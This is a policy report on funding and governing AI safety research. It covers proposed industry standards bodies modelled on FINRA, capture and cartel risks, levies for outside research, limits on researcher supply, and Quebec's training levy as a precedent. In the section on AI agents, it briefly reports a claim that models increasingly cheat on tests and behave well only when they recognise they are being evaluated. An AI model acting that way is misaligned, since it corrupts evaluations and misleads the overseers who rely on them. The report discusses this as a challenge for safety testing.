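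The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* disclosed on 13 September that the three companies had been discussing such a body. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

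According to Asianet Newsable's summary of that report, the Authority would probably support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had the resources to test them thoroughly.

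As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be only a plan. Its backers do not seem to have announced a launch, chief executive, board or budget. In October, Hassabis told a conference that some kind of international standards body would eventually be needed (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*), which doesn't suggest that one was about to open.

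The administration has been putting September's voluntary White House accord into practice, and on 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed it. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unless something replaces this arrangement, each company will pay an auditor it chose itself.

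The reported plan for the Authority copies FINRA's industry funding but leaves out the compulsory membership and the federal supervisor. A broker can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public, but a developer that disliked the Authority's findings could presumably stop paying. No agency could order the Authority to write a stricter rule.

### Limiting the payers' influence

Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Hassabis did, gives the most detailed plan for preventing industry capture. His board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, because giving every company a seat would let each one promote its own interests and make the board too large. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

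A new candidate would need the approval of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors to join the board. Thomas wants independent governors whom developers respect, but this rule would let companies block the people meant to oversee them. On a board with 10 industry governors, six would have to approve, so five could keep out anyone known to be strict. BP's research initiative in the Gulf of Mexico avoided this problem because BP and the Gulf states each appointed half the board.

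Independent board members may not stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. For instance, a board member might join an investment firm that holds AI shares. Annual disclosure would help, as would a rule removing voting rights from anyone who acquired such an interest.

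Control of the board matters less if the payers can cut the budget. Thomas would have the law set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as percentages of spending on computing power. With limits of 0.1% and 0.3% and spending of $100 billion a year, the institute would receive between $100 million and $300 million a year. Fixing the rate for several years at a time would protect the institute further, because a developer whose model failed a test in March could not lobby for a smaller budget that autumn.

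Thomas would collect the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. An earlier objection to this kind of levy was that hospitals and shops would end up paying for it. Thomas considers the breadth an advantage because anyone running foreign models on American computers would contribute too, and no single developer would have much leverage. He is probably too optimistic about leverage, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest providers of computing power, and all three either build frontier models or own shares in companies that do.

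A public supervisor could make the institute act when its members preferred to do nothing. Under Thomas's design, the supervisor could ask the institute for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It would also approve the institute's budget, hear appeals and decide which developers had to join.

The supervisor could also create political problems. Thomas argues that no federal agency is reliably independent now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the institute's independence has to come from its board. He would build the supervisor around the testing staff of CAISI, which has been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he used to work for Anthropic, according to Kahn. The Treasury's cuts to the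 Office of Financial Research also show that a supervisor can weaken a body whose income is secure. A legal minimum for the institute's spending, as well as for the levy, would make that harder.

An American institute may need a supervisor anyway if it has the power to punish. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, published by the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. The courts have not gone that far, but in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. An AI institute that could keep a model off the market would face similar challenges. Funding research raises fewer difficulties because rejecting a grant application doesn't put anyone out of business.

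### Moving between the institute and the developers

The proposals cover movement of staff between the institute and the developers in less detail. An institute engineer who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it, even if the institute's budget is guaranteed. Thomas proposes keeping the institute's expertise current by having developers lend staff to the committees that draft its rules. Some of the people writing the rules would then expect to return to companies that have to follow them.

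An AI institute could require its staff to wait a year before joining any developer whose models they had tested. Financial auditing offers a precedent. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's most senior executives worked on its audit at that firm within the previous year.

Paying people while they waited would be expensive for the institute. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If the institute had 200 engineers and 20 left for developers each year, paying those 20 for a year would add $20 million to a $200 million payroll. That seems worth the money, because many good engineers would refuse to join without it.

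A stricter ban might leave the institute with very few people to hire. The Council on Foreign Relations piece calls technical talent the scarcest resource, and most of it is in the companies. The Standards Authority's working group has reportedly considered Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser. He already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. His OpenAI role is a good reason to keep him away from decisions about the company's models, but excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the institute of much of the field's knowledge.

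### Separate money for standards and testing

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, want separate organisations and separate funding for three functions: writing safety specifications, building the infrastructure for tests, and evaluating models. They would allow only "neutral, non-industry money" to fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks.

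Suppose a test specification requires experts to spend 100 hours trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon. If developers could persuade the specification's writers to accept 10 hours, every later test would be weaker, however honest the testers were. The computers that run the test are much less sensitive, so it matters less who buys them. Companies that fund their own evaluators have been compared to bond issuers that pay for their own ratings.

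This division looks affordable. Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which Congress or a group of foundations could pay. The industry would pay for testing staff and computing power, which could easily cost ten times as much.

Neutral money is harder to find. Government funding comes with political pressure, as CAISI's changes of leadership suggest. Many of the philanthropists interested in AI safety made their fortunes in technology, and some own shares in AI developers. The proposed rule, which excludes any dollar that an AI company generated, might even bar a compulsory levy, though a developer has no more say than any other taxpayer over how its taxes are spent. That seems stricter than necessary, since New York's financial regulator still writes rules for the banks that fund it through compulsory assessments. But the rule would make the specifications easier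 to defend, especially abroad. Nguyen and his colleagues expect American allies to resist treating an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

Even if the money were divided, developers could still decide for each release whether to grant access, as the authors acknowledge. The institute would therefore also need a legal right of access.

### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needed guardrails but objected to those companies deciding who would write the rules and whose interests the rules would protect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,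 warned that companies seeking such exemptions while lobbying for regulation could look as if they were "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Cohere's concern is reasonable, although it competes with these companies and so has its own interest in the argument. Under Thomas's design, foreign developers would have to follow the institute's rules without a vote or a seat on the board. He defends this mainly with the example of a Chinese company, arguing that its staff could not get American security clearances and that Congress would never let them test the most dangerous models. But Cohere, which is Canadian, would have no more say than the Chinese company.

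Fees can also favour large firms. Suppose the institute costs $200 million a year and five developers pay $40 million each. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion of sales and 8% for one with $500 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, and the other four had $20 billion each, the small company would owe about $1.2 million. Lawmakers could therefore solve most of this problem by basing fees on revenue. In any case, Thomas thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

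Large developers could gain a more serious advantage from the institute's rules than from its fees. They could write standards around methods they already use, or require tests that only a company with hundreds of safety staff can prepare for. A 30-day wait would also hurt a start-up with one product more than Google, which can keep selling everything else. Thomas would have the public supervisor decide which developers must join, since existing members would be tempted to choose criteria that favour themselves. FINRA's practice of reserving seats for smaller firms would also be worth copying.

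Frazier proposes replacing the single institute with several private bodies chartered by Congress, each specialising in one danger and answering to the agency that already deals with it. A cybersecurity body, for example, might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Competition between evaluators would encourage better tests and make it harder for a few developers to control all of them. CAISI would set minimum standards to stop developers from shopping for the easiest evaluator. Fines and bans would stay with federal agencies or take effect only after a prompt official review. The proposal addresses the cartel worry well, but it would need far more skilled testers, who are already scarce, than a single body would.

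Other critics doubt that an industry can police itself at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, has called self-regulation "not viable" and said that conflicts of interest were inevitable. These objections apply most strongly to the Standards Authority as reported, and less to Thomas's version, in which a federal agency could overrule the institute.

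### Can only industry afford it?

Defenders reply that only industry can pay for the talent and computing power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that an industry-funded body could finance evaluators and testing infrastructure from member fees instead of annual appropriations. Thomas accepts that Congress could, in theory, give a government regulator the same advantages, but he doesn't expect Congress to let civil servants earn $1 million a year.

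The defenders are probably right about American civil service pay, but their claim that only industry could fund such an institute is less convincing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023 with £100 million, uses taxpayers' money to test frontier models before release. It has recruited staff from leading developers on salaries well below what those companies pay.

Even if the money has to come from AI companies, an independent non-profit could spend it. The non-profit could pay market salaries because its staff wouldn't be civil servants. The companies would have a minority of board seats, or only an advisory role. But they could fairly ask to help design the tests, because they know their own models best.

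### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary pool, the AI Safety Fund, already pays for research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn also contributed. Schmidt used to run Google, and Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Even the philanthropic share would therefore probably fail the Council on Foreign Relations authors' test of neutrality.

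The fund gives grants to outside researchers, including academics and independent groups. From the start, its main purpose was to develop ways of evaluating frontier models and finding their weaknesses. Its calls for proposals have covered biological risks, cybersecurity and AI agents. Most of the work it funds is research, much of it on testing.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that helps organisations work together, originally ran the fund with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build AI models, took over. The fund has no public supervisor or legal guarantee of income to make up for the loss of an outside administrator, though the change doesn't prove that the companies now influence individual grants.

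The fund is also small. It had about $10 million from all its donors at its launch, while Koivula and Tlaie would ask a single large developer to contribute at least that much every year to pay for evaluations. At $500,000 a grant, $10 million would pay for 20 projects before running out.

### How much would go to open research?

None of the larger proposals promises a share of its budget for research that outsiders can choose and publish.

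| Proposal or body | Where the money comes from | Main use | Money for open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Mostly industry | Testing frontier models | None specified; developers would fund their own research |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Presumably its member companies | Standards, auditor qualifications and perhaps testing | None among its reported functions |
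| Thomas's institute | A levy on providers of computing power | Rules, testing and enforcement | None specified |
| Council on Foreign Relations design | Non-industry money for specifications, industry money for infrastructure | Specifications and shared testing tools | Possibly research on measurement |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | Grants, mainly on evaluation | Most of the fund, but only about $10 million at launch |

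Testing AI models well requires research into how to test them. Nguyen and his colleagues write that there is no settled science of how to assess frontier models, because benchmarks become too easy and results often omit any measure of uncertainty. An institute that spent everything on testing would have to use methods that its own experts considered weak, so an institute would probably spend some of its budget on improving them even if nobody required it to.

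But a three-year study of how deception develops during training would still have to compete for money with tests of the next release. A legal earmark for research would help, like the 20% in Britain's gambling levy. If an AI institute received $250 million a year, a 10% share would be $25 million, more than twice what the AI Safety Fund started with.

Governments might classify some of the institute's findings about biological or cyber weapons. To stop secret work from using up the research share, the law could count a grant towards the 10% only if the researchers were free to publish their methods and results, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details.

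## Can outside researchers put the money to good use?

A levy of 0.05% on four technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 would have raised about $360 million for safety research. Four things limit outside researchers' ability to turn that much money into good research, known as their absorptive capacity: the number of qualified people, the computing power they can use, their access to frontier models, and the number of reviewers who can tell good proposals from bad ones.

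Money eases some of these limits much faster than others. A team with a grant can rent chips within days. A fund can probably recruit and train reviewers in about a year. An experienced programmer might become useful to a safety team within months, but a new doctoral student needs about five years. Outside researchers can seldom buy access to an unreleased model at any price.

### How many people, and how much money?

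Rough counts, based on organisations' staff pages and a good deal of guesswork, suggest that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 600 include developers' own safety teams, so perhaps 500 technical researchers worked elsewhere. The technical field had been growing by about 21% a year.

These counts miss many university researchers who work on safety part of the time. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 740 safety papers in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. About three-quarters of the safety papers they have accepted since 2019 have no visible link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. A research fund could therefore draw on more people than the specialist organisations employ.

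Outside funding is growing much faster than the number of researchers. Manifund, a non-profit that runs a grant platform, lists 13 AI safety funders. Together they are known to have given about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Both totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Both also cover advocacy and training as well as research. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Some of the estimates are very uncertain. For example, Manifund expects the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give $64 million, while the *AI safety funder bulletin* cites a plan to give $20 million to $40 million.

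Even so, a $360 million levy would add only about a fifth to the expected total. Philanthropists may already be using up any spare capacity the field had. If so, the case for a levy depends more on who should pay and how reliable the money is than on a general shortage of funds.

METR's funding has grown faster than its hiring. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a commitment can cover several years. But in its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total.

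METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it was short of talent, not money, when it had about 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes would like the team to be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same interview.

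Barnes knows the market well, but METR is unusually selective, so its trouble filling jobs doesn't prove that nobody else could do useful work. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

### What would $360 million buy?

At $500,000 per researcher per year, including computing power, $360 million would pay for 720 people. That is more people than worked in the whole technical safety field in 2025, including developers' own staff. If the field kept growing at 21% a year, it would take about four years to add 720 people, and the fund would have to employ all of them to spend the $360 million.

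The answer changes a lot with the cost per person:

| Annual cost per researcher | People funded | What the money might cover |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 1,440 | A university researcher with modest computing costs |
| $500,000 | 720 | A well-paid specialist with a few GPUs |
| $1 million | 360 | METR's top salary, plus overheads and computing |
| $2 million | 180 | A researcher who runs large experiments or many AI agents |

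An average of $500,000 per researcher is plausible, but some would cost more. OpenAI advertised a safety research job at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. Computing can cost as much as a salary. Renting a GPU at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, so eight GPUs per researcher would add about $210,000 each.

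A higher cost per person makes the shortage of people look less serious only because the same money pays for fewer of them. A fund that pays $1 million for work that a university team would have done for $250,000 has wasted $750,000.

### Eight hundred applications for sixty grants

The best evidence of demand comes from the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Governments, philanthropists and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, support it. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and gave 60 of them a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

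About one applicant in 13 succeeded. A rate this low could mean that good researchers lack money or that many proposals were weak. UK AISI does not appear to have published the scores that would show which, though the stages of the competition offer some clues.

The fund launched with about £15 million and raised another £12 million before announcing the awards. At the average grant size, £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. The extra money therefore seems to have paid for more than 20 further projects that the reviewers thought worth supporting, so those teams were limited by a lack of money.

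Another 41 proposals reached the shortlist but received no funding. These are the most likely examples of unused research capacity, because they had passed a check on relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Funding all 41 at the average rate would have cost about £18 million, roughly 7% of $360 million.

The quality of the other 700 is harder to judge. Some were probably irrelevant, and others might have improved with the kind of help UK AISI's staff gave shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before the final decision. Reviewers also make mistakes. When Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had several reviewers score the same American medical research applications, the reviewers barely agreed. A rejection near the cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a project was bad.

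An earlier UK AISI programme, on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks, had a similar success rate. It received more than 300 applications and awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The grants can't have totalled more than £4 million, so reviewers would have had to reject most applicants however good they were.

Adding up the applications to different funds would overstate demand. Researchers fill in similar forms for as many as five funders, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post announcing a public database of funding opportunities. The post also describes small projects that might need only $30,000 to last another quarter, which is below large funders' minimums. If a levy fund could find these projects, it could support many of them at little cost.

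These competitions suggest that outside researchers could use tens of millions of dollars more each year fairly soon. They don't show that the field could spend hundreds of millions without the quality of the work falling. But applicants respond to funding, and a large, reliable fund would presumably attract people who saw no point in applying for one of 60 grants.

The Alignment Project has itself had problems with reliability. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. Its web page *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to hire two researchers with a grant from that round would have had to look for other funding.

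### When research budgets jump

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that when the American government spent more on research, much of the extra money went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of trained scientists can't grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works could be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, which discouraged their own research.

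Suppose 500 outside researchers cost $500,000 each, or $250 million a year, and a levy adds $360 million. If the field can recruit only 200 more people of the same quality in the first two years, and the funders spend everything, the average cost rises to about $870,000 per person. At the old cost, the 200 recruits would account for only $100 million of the levy, and the other $260 million goes into higher pay, more computing power or waste.

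AI safety might do better than this because a fund can recruit from the much larger machine-learning workforce, whereas an aerospace programme in the 1980s could not easily retrain biologists. But machine-learning engineers have very well-paid alternatives, so hiring them would be expensive.

Grants can become harder to win when research funding grows quickly and then stalls. The US Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. It then let the budget stagnate while prices rose. Universities had hired staff and built laboratories during the boom, and they kept applying for grants. The success rate for research project grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% by 2006.

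In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown in funding caused serious adjustment problems. Young scientists had trained during the expansion and were looking for their first grants when it ended. Freeman and Van Reenen wanted funders to favour younger researchers more, partly because they have more years to use what they learn from a project.

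Part of the trouble is that a sudden budget increase can leave little money for new projects in the following years. Imagine a fund with $100 million a year that pays out every grant in equal instalments over four years. In a normal year, $75 million goes to existing projects and $25 million to new ones. If the budget doubles to $200 million and the fund spends it all, new projects receive $125 million in the first year. Those projects need another $125 million in each of the next three years. Together with the fund's other commitments, that leaves only $25 million a year for new grants. A student who finishes a doctorate a year after the increase competes for the same $25 million as before, but against far more applicants, so the odds are worse than if the budget had never grown.

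### Reviewers, chips and access

A fund can run out of competent reviewers before it runs out of applicants. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants for a living. At $600,000 a grant, $360 million a year would pay for 600 projects. At the Alignment Project's success rate, that implies 8,000 applications. If each takes two hours to screen, and the best eighth take another 18 hours each, reviewing them would take about 34,000 hours, which is a year's work for 20 full-time reviewers.

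A fund could easily pay 20 people, but the best candidates are mostly the researchers it wants to support. Ajeya Cotra, for example, used to lead technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy and now works as a researcher on METR's technical staff, so the field has one fewer experienced grantmaker.

Larger grants save reviewers' time because one decision can keep a whole organisation running. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $22.7 million for general support to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That was more than two and a half times its general grant of April 2025. But if a fund relied on such grants, a few well-known groups would get most of the money, leaving little for newcomers.

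Computing power is the easiest limit to relax, at least for work on models that anyone can download. Epoch AI received $600,000 for computing in July 2026, and the Alignment Project offers its grant-holders cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. A fund could buy both in bulk. Few safety projects need to train a frontier model, which would take more computing power than a fund could buy.

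Developers let very few outsiders study their unreleased models closely. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR is the only evaluator in this top tier of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

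Apollo Research's team at OpenAI also has six members. If five developers each admitted 20 outsiders on these terms, they would give close access to 100 people, far fewer than the 720 a levy might fund. A law could require more places, but every visitor takes up staff time and adds to the developer's security risk.

Much safety research doesn't need this access. The Alignment Project's grants went to economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives for AI systems, and to researchers at Stanford trying to make the results of training more predictable. A levy fund could pay for a lot of work like this immediately. Such work also brings in people who were not competing for jobs at METR.

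### Growing in steps

If there are too few researchers at first, the fund could start small and save the surplus. Suppose the levy raises $360 million a year, and the fund awards $60 million in its first year and increases that by $60 million each year. By the end of the fifth year, it would have saved $900 million. Annual awards would reach $360 million in the sixth year, after the field has had time to grow.

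Legislators might spend a surplus that large on something else, as New York has done with some of its regulator's assessments, and developers could argue that the fund doesn't need their money. Phasing in the levy itself would be safer. A rate of 0.01% on the same capital spending would have raised about $73 million in 2026, and the law could schedule increases to 0.05% over several years.

Delaying safety research is also risky if AI is advancing quickly, because the findings may come too late to change how developers train their models. In Gan's model, early research does more good because its findings reduce the danger for longer. This is a good reason to spend some of the first year's money on training new researchers. A fellowship lasting a few months can show whether a physicist or software engineer is good at safety research, and it costs far less than competing to hire someone who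 already works in the field.

Some delay is unavoidable. Britain's gambling levy had been running for a year before the centre co-ordinating its research programme was due to open.

### Could AI agents fill the gap?

If AI agents can do more of the research, the shortage of people may matter less than the supply of chips. Anthropic's study of automated researchers suggests that one person could supervise many agents on well-defined problems. At $2 million per researcher, $360 million would support 180 people, and the present field could supply that many. The fund would then spend most of its money on chips, which it can buy quickly.

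Developers already seem to be gaining a lot from their own agents. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate covers progress in capabilities, not safety research, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

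Even if safety research speeds up in the same way, outside researchers may benefit less than developers. Developers can use their strongest models before releasing them, so outside researchers may always be working with weaker agents, even with a larger computing budget.

People will also remain important for judging results. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Someone has to work out whether a good score means that a model is safe or only that it behaves well when watched, and it would be risky to hand that judgement to a similar model.

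It seems quite likely that chips and access will become the tighter limits on experiments with clear scores, while skilled people stay scarce for evaluation and for choosing what to study. A legislature can't know how fast this will happen, so it shouldn't fix the shares of the fund that go to salaries and computing. The fund's managers could adjust them every year.

### Paying in computing power or access

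Developers could pay part of a levy in computing power and model access, which outsiders find hardest to obtain. METR already receives free tokens. OpenAI is also supplying Apollo with computing power, selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, according to Mowshowitz's account of OpenAI's agreements with evaluators.

A developer that pays in kind, with credits for using its models, can spend much less than it owes. If it owes $100 million and offers credits worth that much at its normal rates, but serving the model costs it only $40 million, it has cut its bill by more than half. It also chooses which models the researchers use. They would find it hard to compare that developer's models with a rival's, and the company might be able to see their experiments.

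A fund could limit these problems by accepting credits only when its researchers ask for them, and by valuing them at what the developer spends to provide them. It would hold the credits itself so that a developer couldn't withdraw them from researchers who criticize it. Cash should still make up most of the payment, because the fund can't pay salaries with credits.

Giving outside researchers access to unreleased models shouldn't reduce a company's levy by much, if at all. Such access has no market price, and a company could claim a large deduction for letting a friendly team look at something harmless. A small, fixed discount would be harder to abuse, and a legal duty to give evaluators access would be better still.

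### Bidding for the same staff

More outside money could set off a bidding war that raises salaries without adding many people to the field. METR already advertises base salaries competitive with those at leading AI companies. Developers can usually pay more and also offer shares.

AI developers can offer researchers higher pay than universities and a closer view of the technology. Shakeel Hashim's newsletter *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026) listed academics who had left universities for the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind. One was Chad Jones, the economist who estimated how much society should spend on reducing AI's risk of causing human extinction. Professors of economics, philosophy and political science in the United States typically earn between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim thought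 access to the technology might attract academics more than pay.

A levy fund could match AI developers' salaries more easily than the access to models they give their researchers. UK AISI has had some success recruiting with a public mission, a large computing budget and early access to leading models. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, including some senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

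Each such hire adds an outside researcher but may remove one from a developer's safety team. That can still be worthwhile, because the researcher can then publish findings and criticise the company. But the developer loses someone who could have applied outside research to its products. If 100 people move from developers to non-profits, the fund will report 100 new posts even though the total number of safety researchers hasn't changed.

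Demand for testers is rising. California's governor signed two bills in September that create a state register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, CNBC reported. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors. A research fund that simply outbid these employers could leave too few competent people to do the audits.

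Large firms may supply some of the extra testers. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to examine its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its blog post announcing the work that long-term funding for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported. Consultancies can move staff from other work much faster than universities can train new testers, but those staff may need a lot of help before they can assess a frontier model.

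The fund could reduce the bidding by paying to bring new people into the field. It might support doctoral places, pay to cover professors' teaching while they learn the subject, and offer established engineers a year's salary to try safety research. Its managers should report how many of the people they fund are new to the field and where the others used to work.

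## Can one rule combine in-house spending and a levy?

An in-house mandate keeps safety researchers close to the models, while a levy can pay for research that developers would neglect. A legislature that wants both could set a single obligation and let each developer meet part of it with its own research. Quebec and Brazil have used such obligations since the 1990s. Quebec has a spend-or-pay rule for worker training. Brazil's oil contracts divide a research obligation into shares, and some of the money has to go to universities and research institutes.

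### Quebec's training law

Quebec's 1995 law requires employers with payrolls above C$2 million to spend at least 1% of payroll on training or pay the shortfall into a training fund. The rule still applied when the Montreal research centre CIRANO published *Quebec's 1% Act at 30*. An employer with a payroll of C$50 million, for example, must spend C$500,000. If it spends only C$300,000, it pays the remaining C$200,000 to the provincial tax agency, which passes the money to the fund.

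Few employers pay into the fund. The law covered 9,589 employers in 2020, and 88.7% of them reported spending the full 1% themselves, according to a five-year review by Quebec's employment ministry (2023), *Loi favorisant le développement et la reconnaissance des compétences de la main-d'œuvre*. Another 1,086 employers paid the fund a total of C$29.7 million, or about C$27,000 each. This total was 2.8% of what employers put into training that year. If an AI developer owed $1 billion under a similar rule and paid the same share, the fund would receive $28 million.

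An employer that pays the levy isn't necessarily neglecting its staff. In a 2018 survey, 61% of organisations that spent less than 1% said they had already met their training needs, and 39% said they couldn't spare workers from production.

The fund distributes the money as training grants. Employers, unions, community groups and educators sit on the commission that helps the ministry plan its programmes. Since 2021 the fund's main programmes have given grants only to organisations that represent several companies or their workers, so an employer can't apply on its own to get its payment back. An AI fund would need a similar rule to stop a developer from paying its shortfall and then winning the money back as a grant.

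### Did employers train more?

The high compliance rate doesn't show that the law caused the training. Some Quebec multinationals were already spending 8% to 10% of payroll on training, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Approaching its 15th anniversary, 'one-per-cent training law' seen as one more tax*. A 1% target gives such companies no reason to spend more, and a safety target would be just as ineffective for a developer that already exceeded it.

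Better evidence comes from 2015, when the government raised the payroll threshold from C$1 million to C$2 million, roughly halving the number of employers the law covered. In *Rapport d'évaluation*, Savard and Blais (2020) compared surveys from before and after the change.

| Annual payroll | Offered structured training in 2014 | Offered it in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| C$500,000 to C$1 million, exempt throughout | 54.5% | 51.8% |
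| C$1 million to C$2 million, exempt from 2015 | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| C$2 million or more, covered throughout | 95.1% | 93.7% |

After allowing for differences such as industry and size, Savard and Blais estimated that the exemption made employers 14 to 17 percentage points less likely to offer training. Of the newly exempt employers that offered no training in 2018, 57% gave the exemption as a reason. This is good evidence that the law had an effect. However, the study had only two years of data and measured whether employers offered any structured training, not how much.

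The study also couldn't show whether employers replaced courses with informal teaching on the job. An earlier exemption for smaller employers, in 2004, suggests that some did. Benoit Dostie studied it in *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?*. Savard and Blais report that he found the average intensity of classroom training fell by 13.2%, while training on the job rose by 10.4%. So part of the law's effect had probably been to shift employers toward the kind of training that counted. A developer under a safety rule might likewise turn informal work, such as a safety researcher advising a product team, into formal projects that an auditor would accept.

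The employment ministry says it can't assess the quality of the extra training and mainly measures spending. Employers are supposed to file a separate form describing their training, but fewer than 60% did so in 2020, and the ministry can't verify the answers. Its review suggested abolishing the form to save employers work.

After three decades, Quebec has evidence that its training law changed what companies do, but little evidence about what workers learned. Dostie, Dufour and Merrigan (2026), in *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement*, concluded that the law had clearly made employers more likely to train. But they couldn't say whether it was effective, because researchers hadn't studied the quality of the training or its effect on productivity. They also found no strong theoretical reason to assume that Quebec employers would seriously underinvest without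 the law. An early comparison with Ontario found that Quebec companies spent more on training without much effect on profits, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec firms training more but not improving bottom line*. Profit is a crude test, though, because so many other things affect it.

### Brazil's oil research clause

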